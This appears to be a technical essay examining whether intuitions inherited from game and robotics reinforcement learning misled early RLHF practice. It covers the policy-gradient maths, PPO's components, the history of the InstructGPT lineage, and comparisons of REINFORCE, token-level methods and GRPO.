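# Did Inherited Reinforcement Learning Intuitions Mislead Early Language Model Alignment Practice?

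## How is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and what would count as being misled?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. During the 2010s, researchers combined RL with neural networks, a practice usually called deep RL, and built programs that played Atari games, Go and the video game Dota 2, and that steered simulated robots.

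A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and only then turns it into an assistant. Everything after the first stage is called post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that set the pattern for post-training, was originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Language model training inherited both the algorithms and their users' intuitions about what makes training unstable, what makes it slow and what a reward should look like.

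Some practitioners now think part of that inheritance was a mistake. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues against the standard algorithm, and opens with Abraham Maslow's remark that people whose only tool is a hammer are tempted to treat everything as a nail. Judging whether these practitioners are right requires some knowledge of how the algorithm works.

### The parts, in a game and in a chatbot

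*Part 1* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course on deep RL sets out the standard vocabulary, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps it onto text generation. The table applies the terms to Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and to a chatbot that has to name the capital of Australia.

| Term | Pong | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
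| Policy: the rule that gives each possible action a probability | A network that turns the screen image into a probability of moving up | The language model itself |
| State: the situation in which the policy acts | The current screen | The question plus the answer so far |
| Action | Move the paddle up or down | Add one token |
| Transition: how one state leads to the next | The game moves the ball and the opponent | The new token joins the text |
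| Episode: one complete run | One game, up to 21 points | One complete answer |
| Reward | +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, 0 at all other moments | 0 until the end, then one score for the whole answer |
| Return: the rewards of the episode added up | The final margin, if no discount applies | That one score |

Many implementations treat the complete answer as a single action instead, in which case the episode is only one step long.

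The return usually includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred moves from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. OpenAI's two reasons for discounting are that sooner is better than later and that an endless sum of rewards may never settle on a finite value. Language model developers normally set γ to 1, because an answer always ends and it doesn't matter whether the good part comes early.

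The value of a state is the return that the policy can expect from there on. Nobody knows it exactly, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict it. A baseline is any number that the algorithm subtracts from the return so that the update depends on whether the result was better than expected. The critic's prediction can serve as the baseline. The advantage of an action is the return minus the baseline. Suppose the chatbot has written "The capital of Australia is" and goes on to the right answer three times in ten. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of that state is 0.3. With that value as the baseline, writing "Canberra" has an advantage of 0.7 and writing "Sydney" −0.3.

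### One update, worked through

PPO and the other algorithms that made RLHF popular all descend from one formula, the policy gradient:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, Δθ for the change in the weights, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the formula into two parts. The gradient term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The factor A scores how good the action was, so the update makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

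This example treats the whole answer as the action and gives the chatbot only two possible answers. It answers "Sydney" with probability 0.7 and reward 0, or "Canberra" with probability 0.3 and reward 1. The example assumes that the chatbot has one adjustable score for each answer and that a softmax converts the two scores into probabilities. The gradient for a sampled answer then raises that answer's score by one minus its probability and lowers the other score by the same amount. The table shows the resulting push on the "Canberra" score, first with the raw reward as A and then with the average reward, 0.3, subtracted as a baseline.

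| Sampled answer | How often | Push, no baseline | Push, baseline 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.7 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Canberra | 0.3 | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Average | | +0.21 | +0.21 |

With or without the baseline, the average update pushes towards the right answer by the same amount. One average-sized step, at a learning rate of 1, raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.30 to about 0.39. But the baseline reduces the variance of the push by about two thirds. Without it, seven samples in ten do nothing and the other three give a large push, whereas with it every sample moves the scores the right way. Lambert gives the general result that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Much of the machinery of deep RL exists to reduce this variance, because a noisy update can undo what earlier ones achieved.

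The formula follows from a short piece of algebra. The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. Its slope with respect to the weights is the sum of reward times ∇π. Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, the slope is also the average of reward times ∇ log π over answers that the model itself produces, so a developer can estimate it by sampling those answers. Nobody has to differentiate the reward, so it can come from a game, a person or a computer program. The slope also has no term for the rules of the environment, because the weights do not affect them. For an answer of many tokens, log π is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, so the same reward multiplies every token's term. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, dates from 1992 and already includes the baseline.

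### Three stages and four networks

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used what became the standard method to turn GPT-3, a model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three stages.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1 means a probability of about 73%.

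Reinforcement learning enters only in the third stage. The model answers prompts from a further set of 31,000, this time with no human labels, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the weights. PPO is a policy gradient method from 2017 with two additions: a critic, and a limit on how far one round of updates can move the policy. The quantity it maximizes is

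r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score and π_ref the frozen model from the first stage. The second term is the KL penalty. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, that answer pays a charge of 0.69 times β. The charge exists because the reward model is only an imitation of human judgment, and a policy under enough pressure will drift towards answers that score well and read badly. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial for this reason: without it the model's text loses coherence.

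The recipe worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

PPO also takes a lot of memory because it keeps up to four networks loaded at once. The policy writes the answer, the reward model scores it, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic predicts the return at every token. Training updates only the policy and the critic. Lambert counts the policy, the reward model and the reference model as common to RLHF in general, so PPO adds only the critic. The extra memory and computation depend on the critic's size. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which is small beside a 175-billion-parameter policy, but a developer who makes the critic another copy of the policy has a second full-sized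 model to train.

Training on verifiable rewards uses the same kind of update but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says this method has let developers scale up reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, since they have no reward model to train or over-optimize.

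### Where the conditions differ

Deep RL's techniques were answers to particular difficulties, and at least four features of games and robot control produced them.

A new Pong network starts out moving its paddle at random, and almost everything it tries is bad. It improves only when it happens upon a good action, its early estimates of which actions are good are poor, and one oversized update can wreck what little it has learned. The policy in RLHF, by contrast, has been pretrained on a large part of the internet and usually fine-tuned on demonstrations as well. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this fundamentally changes the problem. Although the vocabulary is huge, nearly all the probability at each step is on a few tokens, so they expect destructively large or noisy updates to be rare. But training can also damage far more in a pretrained policy than in a random one, and Lambert traces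 the need for the KL penalty to this risk.

In a game or a physical world, the environment can be unpredictable. It can change on its own, and the same action in the same state can lead to different places, so we can learn little about an action from the single return that follows it. When a language model generates text, the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, and Yang and colleagues conclude that all the randomness comes from the policy's own choices. This holds for a model that writes one answer and stops, which is the kind early RLHF trained. It fails once a model searches the web or runs code in the middle of an episode, because the results are not the model's own text. Lambert, in a lecture, dates the turn towards this kind of training to 2026.

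Rewards arrive less often in language model training than in many other reinforcement learning tasks, which makes language harder in this respect. A Pong player receives a reward or penalty after every point, and in many control tasks a reward follows every step. A chatbot may write several hundred tokens before it receives a single score. As Ahmadian and colleagues describe PPO, only the token that ends the answer receives the reward model's score, and the others receive only their share of the KL penalty. Someone who thinks of each token as an action will see a severe problem in working out which tokens earned the score. The difference is one of degree, since a game of Go also produces only one result, at the end.

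A robot that has dropped a cup cannot return to the moment before and try another grip, and Gym, the standard toolkit of deep RL environments, allows a reset only to the start of an episode. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) points out that language generation has no such restriction, because a developer can feed any half-finished answer back to the model and have it continue as often as desired. Go and chess are similar in this respect, but most deep RL settings are not. A program that cannot return to a state has to predict the state's value, which is the critic's job. With a language model, the developer can measure the value instead. If about three of ten sampled continuations of "The capital of Australia is" are right, the value is near 0.3. Sampling several answers to the same prompt applies this method at the start of the episode, and Lambert remarks that such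 sampling comes naturally with language models and much less so with a robot.

So three of the four differences make the language model's task easier, and the other makes it harder, at least on the token-by-token view. In Lambert's comparison, the main difficulty also changes, from balancing exploration and exploitation in classical reinforcement learning to over-optimizing the reward in RLHF and generalizing across tasks when the rewards are verifiable.

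### A test for "misled"

A change of conditions does not show that anybody went wrong. Borrowed tools often work in places for which nobody designed them, and InstructGPT is a case in point. The charge that an intuition from deep RL misled language model practice needs three things to be true:

1. The intuition is false of language models.
2. Developers acted on it.
3. Acting on it cost something that a known alternative would have saved.

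Whether a belief was false depends on when it was held. Before RLHF became popular, several studies found that REINFORCE was too noisy for text, where the number of possible actions is enormous. Ahmadian and colleagues do not dispute those findings, but reply that the models in those studies started from random or weak weights. If that is right, a researcher who kept the belief too long was out of date rather than foolish, because it was sound for the models of 2016 but not for a well-pretrained one.

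The discount factor shows why the second condition matters. Deep RL practice often discounts later rewards, but there is little reason to do so within a single answer. Developers noticed this and set γ to 1, so the factor remains in the equations but has no effect. Many apparent misfits may be similar, such as an odd word, a redundant term in a formula, or a safeguard that rarely takes effect. They make the method look strange to newcomers but do almost no harm. A misfit matters more if it fills memory, needs a specialist to tune it, produces a worse model, or keeps people from trying something better. That last kind of harm is real but hard to measure.

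The word "known" is meant to exclude hindsight. REINFORCE had been in print for thirty years when InstructGPT appeared, and a version that takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt dates from 2019. Direct preference optimization, which uses neither a reward model nor sampling, came out in 2023, so the InstructGPT team cannot have been misled into passing it over. REINFORCE with the full answer as one action is a less clear case, because Ahmadian and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet explored it for aligning large language models. A method untried for this purpose still counts as known, but neglecting it is easier to excuse.

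The best evidence on this question comes from experiments that remove or replace one part inherited from reinforcement learning and leave the rest alone. For example, Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively, then kept every setting and changed only how it estimates the advantage. Comparisons between whole systems are weaker evidence, because the effects of different data or tuning can be mistaken for the effects of different ideas.

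## What did the first teams take over from games and robotics, and what else was available?

Five papers lead from Atari to the chatbots of 2022, and a small group of people connects them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the true score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the reward at every step. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip.

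Christiano and colleagues treated everything after the reward model as a traditional reinforcement learning problem that any suitable algorithm could solve. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy and a critic together. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far one update can move the policy. They kept the parameter settings that worked on ordinary tasks and adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for varied choices.

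They justified their preference for policy gradient methods by saying that new comparisons kept changing the reward during training, and that these methods had coped with changing rewards elsewhere. But REINFORCE is also a policy gradient method, so this was not a reason to prefer anything more elaborate.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language, using the PPO algorithm. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize articles. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's about 86% of the time.

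*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The team collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, so the reward stayed fixed during each run. In 2017, a reward that changed during training had been a reason to use policy gradients.

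Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summarizing to following instructions in general. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used it to build an assistant with 52 billion parameters, without the supervised fine-tuning stage.

Paul Christiano is an author of the first four papers. Dario Amodei worked on the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers and then on the assistant at Anthropic. Tom Brown worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers and the assistant, and Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper and InstructGPT. Alec Radford, who co-wrote the PPO paper, worked on the 2019 and 2020 projects, and John Schulman, its first author, worked on InstructGPT.

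### Christiano's account

Christiano later defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions and train it towards those they rate highly. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical for what he calls boring reasons, so they took no interest in its deeper difficulties. More ambitious schemes, in which AI systems help people judge, depend on the same expensive feedback. He wanted to get the basic version working first so that others would have a reason to work on what came next.

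The first teams intended early on to work on language, but they started in areas where deep RL already worked. In mid-2017 Christiano and Radford built a language prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year and was more convinced than Christiano that language was the domain to study, started the larger team that finished the 2019 project.

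Christiano does not discuss the choice of PPO in the essay. If the open question was whether a practical amount of human feedback could train a model at all, it made sense to use an existing optimizer and avoid a second open question. He also thinks that imitation learning, which trains a model on good examples alone, works nearly as well as RLHF. He wrote the essay in answer to critics who say that RLHF sped up dangerous AI progress, so it is better evidence for the motives and the dates than for how much the method mattered.

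### The parts they copied and the parts they changed

| Part | What the language model teams did | Copied or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Ziegler and colleagues took PPO2 from Baselines, OpenAI's library of deep RL programs, and the later teams stayed with PPO | Copied |
| Updates per batch | Four passes over each batch of answers in 2019 and 2020, one pass for InstructGPT | Copied, then cut |
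| Remaining PPO settings | Ziegler and colleagues left them at their defaults | Copied |
| Advantage estimate | Stiennon and colleagues used a method from a 2016 paper on continuous control, with its setting λ at 0.95 | Copied |
| Reward scaling | Ziegler and colleagues rescaled rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, much as the 2017 team had | Copied |
| Critic | OpenAI's teams trained one in 2019, 2020 and 2022 | Copied |
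| Critic's weights | Shared with the policy in 2019, separate from 2020 | Changed after one paper |
| Discount factor | Set to 1 | Changed at once |
| Timing of the reward | One score for the whole text, in place of a predicted reward at every step | Changed at once |
| KL penalty | Added to the reward | Changed at once |

The λ in the table sets how much the advantage estimate depends on the critic. At 0 it uses the critic's prediction one step ahead, and at 1 it uses the reward actually received. Stiennon and colleagues separated the critic from the policy because the critic's updates could partly destroy the pretrained model early in training.

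Most of the changes the teams made immediately were to the definition of the task: what the reward is, when it arrives, whether later rewards count for less, and how far the model may stray from ordinary text. They evidently considered how language differs from Atari when they set the objective, but they left the optimizer, which accounts for most of what they copied, largely unchanged.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic write that there is "no good reason" to use the preference model's raw score as the reward, and that they do so for simplicity because earlier work did. They also kept the KL penalty but set its coefficient to 0.001, fifty times smaller than the one Stiennon and colleagues used, and say the penalty may be wholly unnecessary. Its size supports this. Their policy's KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically stayed below 0.1. A gap of 0.1 between two answers'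 scores moves the predicted preference only from 50% to about 52.5%.

A copied default is weak evidence of an intuition, since a team that leaves a setting alone may have no opinion about it. Stated reasons are better evidence, but the teams gave only brief ones. Ouyang and colleagues introduce PPO as a step they took from the 2020 summarization work. Bai and colleagues say they use it "to stabilize RL training", which expresses a belief from deep RL that training is unstable unless the algorithm restrains it.

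The inherited algorithm needed a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 40 days on a machine with eight GPUs. Their critic was as large as the policy. But the figure covers the whole run, and a simpler algorithm would have saved only part of it, because the policy would still have to generate a million summaries and the reward model would have to score them.

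### What language researchers had already tried

Machine translation researchers had been using REINFORCE for years by then. In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning to address two weaknesses in the usual training. A translation model learns by predicting the next word of correct translations, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. Developers also judge the model by scores such as BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation and provides no gradient for training. REINFORCE avoids both problems because it trains the model on its own output and needs only a numerical score for that output.

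The results were mixed. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found the method effective but unstable. They compared ways to stabilize it, including baselines and reward shaping, which gives partial credit before a translation is finished. They also set a record on a Chinese-to-English benchmark. According to *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, such gains were hard to obtain over stronger systems, and Google's translation team found that its improvement in BLEU did not show up in human evaluations.

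The most damaging study was *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019). They trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a constant reward of 1, whatever the system wrote, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

A reward that carries no information can still improve a translation model's BLEU score. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and every sample earns a reward of 1. By the arithmetic of the Canberra example, sampling the likely token raises its score by 0.1, and sampling the unlikely token raises its score by 0.9. On average the two effects cancel. But nine samples in ten are the likely token, and the model rarely meets the same partial sentence more than a few times, so it may never sample the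 unlikely one. The token that was already likely then becomes more likely, which tends to raise BLEU. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant baseline to bring the expected reward to zero, the system stopped learning, which strengthened their suspicion that it had learned very little from the reward.

They also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from a real translation model's probabilities. The reward was 2 for the target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the target the most likely token only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the first choice was wrong, the right token was outside the top three about half the time.

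Anyone choosing an algorithm in 2019 could reasonably have read this as a warning against plain REINFORCE. Choshen and colleagues pointed out that almost every possible sentence is wrong, and that deep RL had mostly dealt with far smaller sets of actions. They advised importing more from deep RL, such as better exploration and learning from another policy's samples. PPO had a critic to reduce noise and a limit on each update, so it looked like the careful option.

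Yet the same results were encouraging for anyone starting from a strong pretrained model, since REINFORCE should work well if the right choice is already near the top. Ahmadian and colleagues replied that the older studies began from weak models, but this is only partly true of Choshen and colleagues' study, whose translation system was pretrained and already chose the right token in about two thirds of cases. A larger difference is in the reward, because Choshen and colleagues assumed exactly one right token at each point, while a reward model can give many different answers a high score. A model trained on human feedback therefore has far more to reinforce. The criticisms were still under debate in 2021, when *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* took them up again.

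The KL penalty came from a neighbouring line of work on generating sequences. *Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, describes how to improve a trained sequence model with rewards while keeping it close to what it learned from data. One application was music, with rewards based on music theory. The objective is

E[r] / c − KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the original model, q the new one, r the reward and c a constant. Multiplying by c leaves the best policy unchanged and gives E[r] − c · KL(q ‖ p), which is the RLHF objective with c in place of β. Jaques and colleagues applied the method to dialogue in 2019, using signs of human preference as the reward. Ziegler and colleagues credit both projects for the penalty, although they replaced Jaques's modified Q-learning, which learns the values of actions, with PPO.

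The penalty is older than either project. Jaques and colleagues took it from KL control, a branch of control theory. But it reached RLHF through people who were already generating sequences with pretrained models and had seen those models lose what they had learned when trained to maximize a reward.

### Why PPO stayed

PPO remained the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models until about 2024. The published record shows that each team borrowed from and cited the one before it, and that two researchers who co-wrote the PPO paper worked on the projects at OpenAI. It also shows that outsiders found the work hard to repeat.

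Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance complained in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) that the absence of open-source implementations was holding back research. That was slightly too strong, because Ziegler and colleagues had released training code in 2019, though only for a 124-million-parameter model and only for the version that collects all its human feedback in advance. Zheng and colleagues described PPO as unstable, sensitive to its settings and awkward to scale because it involves coordinating four models. They blamed part of the trouble on sparse rewards and inefficient exploration, which are standard complaints in deep RL. They wrote that the cost of trial and error made researchers afraid to attempt RLHF at all. Their remedy was a better version of PPO, called PPO-max.

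A year later, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, gave three reasons why OpenAI's method was hard to reproduce: small coding details can disrupt training, answers to general instructions are hard to evaluate, and each run takes a long time. They returned to Reddit summaries, which are short and easier to judge, and reproduced the 2020 finding that results improve with model size. They also listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered.

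One detail concerns dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO compares an answer's probability before and after an update. Dropout makes the two probabilities differ even if the model hasn't changed, so the team had to disable it. Another detail concerns the token that marks the end of a text. If a developer also uses it as padding, the model may never learn to stop. Even with these details settled, two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model produced text that earned high rewards, but GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred it to the human summaries less than 20% of the time.

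But only six of the listed details fall under PPO training, with ten under the reward model. A developer who replaced PPO with REINFORCE in 2022 would still have had to get most of the list right. The difficulty of reproducing RLHF is therefore weaker evidence against PPO than it seems, though it helps explain why few outsiders could test anything else.

No author in this line of papers says that the team kept PPO because its inventor was a colleague, or because a comparison would have taken too much compute. Both explanations are inferences, but plausible ones. An algorithm is easier to use with an expert nearby, and at 320 GPU-days a run, comparing two algorithms with three repeats each would have taken 1,920 GPU-days. Compute is a weaker explanation at small scale, where Huang and colleagues were able to run four repeats at every model size. Still, researchers at the large laboratories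 had some reason to distrust small experiments. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF worsened their small models' performance on standard tests and improved that of the large ones, and they warned that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

Outside those laboratories, many developers stopped using reinforcement learning instead of simplifying it. By 2024, Huang and colleagues had listed three families of openly available models, Zephyr, Tulu and Mixtral, as trained with DPO. This may have left no one to advocate for simple reinforcement learning, because the groups with the means to test it already had a version of PPO that worked, and those that struggled with PPO could use DPO instead.

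## Is writing an answer one action or a long series of actions?

A language model writes one token at a time, so people who have trained agents to play games tend to see each token as a move. On this token-level view, a 300-token answer is an episode of 300 actions, each of which changes the state. On the whole-answer view, the prompt is the only state and the complete answer is the only action. Researchers call a problem with one action per episode a bandit, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine on which each pull of the lever is a separate game. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees relevant information, such as a prompt, before acting.

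Early RLHF teams treated an answer as both one action and a series of actions. The InstructGPT team called its environment a bandit, which presents a prompt, receives an answer, scores it and ends the episode. But the team's PPO program applied the KL penalty at each token and trained a critic to predict the return at every token, as if each token were a separate action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call this an "interesting contradiction". The reward model learns from comparisons between complete answers, so its score treats the answer as one action, while the critic and the updates work on single tokens. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, noticed the same mismatch in open-source PPO programs and suspect that it is one reason for their disappointing results.

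The contradiction is real, but it has less effect on training than one might expect.

### Why the two views usually agree

Suppose the chatbot writes "Canberra" as two tokens, "Can" with probability 0.5 and then "berra" with probability 0.6, so that the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Since an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities,

A · ∇ log π(y | x) = A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + A · ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

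The left side, the update for one large action with advantage A, equals the right side, the update for many small actions that each have advantage A. Lambert explains that, in code, a whole-answer method computes one advantage and copies it to every token.

This equality holds under three conditions. Transitions must be deterministic, so that choosing the tokens amounts to choosing the answer. The discount factor must be 1, or tokens at different distances from the reward would count differently. And every token must receive the same advantage. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) includes the first two conditions in its definition of text generation, along with a reward that arrives only with the answer's last token.

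The third condition can be relaxed, because a baseline that depends only on the state does not change the average gradient. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to text, where the baseline may differ from token to token. The two views therefore still agree on average when a critic only supplies a baseline. They differ on average only if the critic's predictions replace part of the actual reward, which happens when the setting λ is below 1.

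The equality also assumes that the model being updated is still the model that wrote the answer. PPO violates this assumption a little, because it splits each batch of answers into several updates and the model changes after each one. To correct for the change, an algorithm multiplies each term by a ratio of new to old probability. The whole-answer view requires the ratio for the complete answer, which is the product of all the token ratios, while PPO uses each token's own ratio. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the token-level version as a first-order approximation to the whole-answer one, which is good as long as the model has barely changed. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) gives a bound on the error, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows with the total change across the answer. The approximation is therefore riskier for long answers.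 If every token of a 1,000-token answer has become 0.1% more likely, each token's ratio is 1.001, but the whole answer has become 2.7 times as likely.

### What a game-style discount would have done

The token-level view could have done serious damage if developers had kept the discount factor often used with it. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 0.004%. In an answer of that length, the last 100 tokens would receive about 63% of the credit and the first 500 less than 1%. The opening lines of a mathematical solution often determine which method the model will try, yet they would have received almost no credit, while most of it went to the wording of the last few sentences. The discount would also have favoured shorter answers simply for being shorter. At the first token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would be worth about 0.37 if the answer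 were 100 tokens long and 0.13 if it were 200.

The early teams avoided all this by setting γ to 1.

### A test of the two views

Ahmadian and colleagues argue for treating the whole answer as one action. Because transitions are deterministic and the score comes only at the end, they see no need to treat a half-finished answer as a state. They tested this in a larger set of experiments in which they removed PPO's components one at a time.

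They used two public collections of human preferences: the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project, with 93,000 comparisons, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with 112,000. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on both, and Meta's Llama-7B on the dialogues only. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning, then used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. On each task, all the reinforcement learning methods trained against the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, which were human-written summaries for Reddit and the replies that people had preferred for the dialogues.

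The relevant comparison is between two simple methods. REINFORCE treats the complete answer as a single action, while the method Ahmadian and colleagues call vanilla policy gradient treats each token as an action. Neither clips its updates or uses predictions in place of the actual reward. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the reference answers.

| Task and model | Whole answer as one action | Each token as an action |
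|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Dialogue, Pythia | 37.9 | 36.4 |
| Dialogue, Llama | 55.3 | 52.3 |

The whole-answer method was slightly ahead each time, and it needs one fewer network because it has no critic. But with about 1,000 test answers per method, chance could easily produce a two-point difference, so a safe conclusion is that the token-level method gained nothing from its extra complexity.

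The two methods also used different baselines, so the experiment is not a pure test of the two views. The token-level method took its baseline from a trained critic, and the whole-answer method used a running average of past rewards. Since the views agree on the average gradient, this difference may well account for any gap in the results. The experiment mainly shows that making a separate prediction for every token was not worthwhile on these tasks. The answers were also short, averaging 47 and 39 tokens for the two Llama models on the dialogues, which leaves little room for confusion about which part of an answer deserved the reward. A solution to a hard mathematics problem can be a hundred times longer.

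The token-level view is more useful if each token gets its own reward. DPO's inventors derived it as a bandit method, but Rafailov and colleagues proved that it implicitly learns a reward for each token. Building on this, Zhong and colleagues trained a model with DPO, then used PPO with a reward for each token based on how much more likely it was under the DPO model than under the starting model. With Llama-3-8B as the starting model, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, from 19.5% with ordinary PPO to 27.0%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the score rose from 16.2 to 20.3.

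The paper also makes a theoretical argument for token rewards. With a vocabulary of A tokens and answers of length H, a learner that gets only one score per answer may have to try all Aᴴ answers to find the best, whereas token rewards let it rule out whole branches after a bad start. With two tokens and a length of three, that can mean four trials instead of eight. But the argument assumes that the learner starts with no idea which answers are good, and a pretrained model already has a very good idea. Part of the experimental gain also comes from the DPO model, a source of information that ordinary PPO didn't have. Still, adding the token rewards into one score would lose the information about which tokens earned them.

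### Is it reinforcement learning in name only?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same equivalence and makes a more radical claim, that the usual way of applying reinforcement learning to language models reduces it to a kind of supervised learning. The paper focuses its critique on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns the result to every token of the answer as its advantage.

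Samineni and colleagues blame two assumptions. The first is that a state is nothing but the sequence of past actions. The second is that every token shares equally in the credit. They then simplify GRPO's objective in four steps:

1. They remove the KL penalty, citing evidence that it has little effect.
2. They assume that no update is large enough for clipping to matter.
3. They move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for all of them.
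4. They sort the answers into correct and incorrect ones, as the reward can only be 1 or 0.

The remaining objective is to make the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of incorrect answers less likely, with certain weights. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

To test the claim, Samineni and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, which consists of primary-school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, where the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Each method sampled five answers per question. On GSM8K, GRPO and filtered fine-tuning gave nearly identical results, raising accuracy from 0.6% to about 65% for the smaller model and from 22.7% to about 85% for the larger. On Countdown, filtered fine-tuning did slightly better with the smaller model and GRPO did better with the larger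 one, with best results of about 45% and 70% respectively. Samineni and colleagues ran each method twice and count the two methods as equal. Training only on incorrect answers gave similar results on GSM8K but much worse ones on Countdown.

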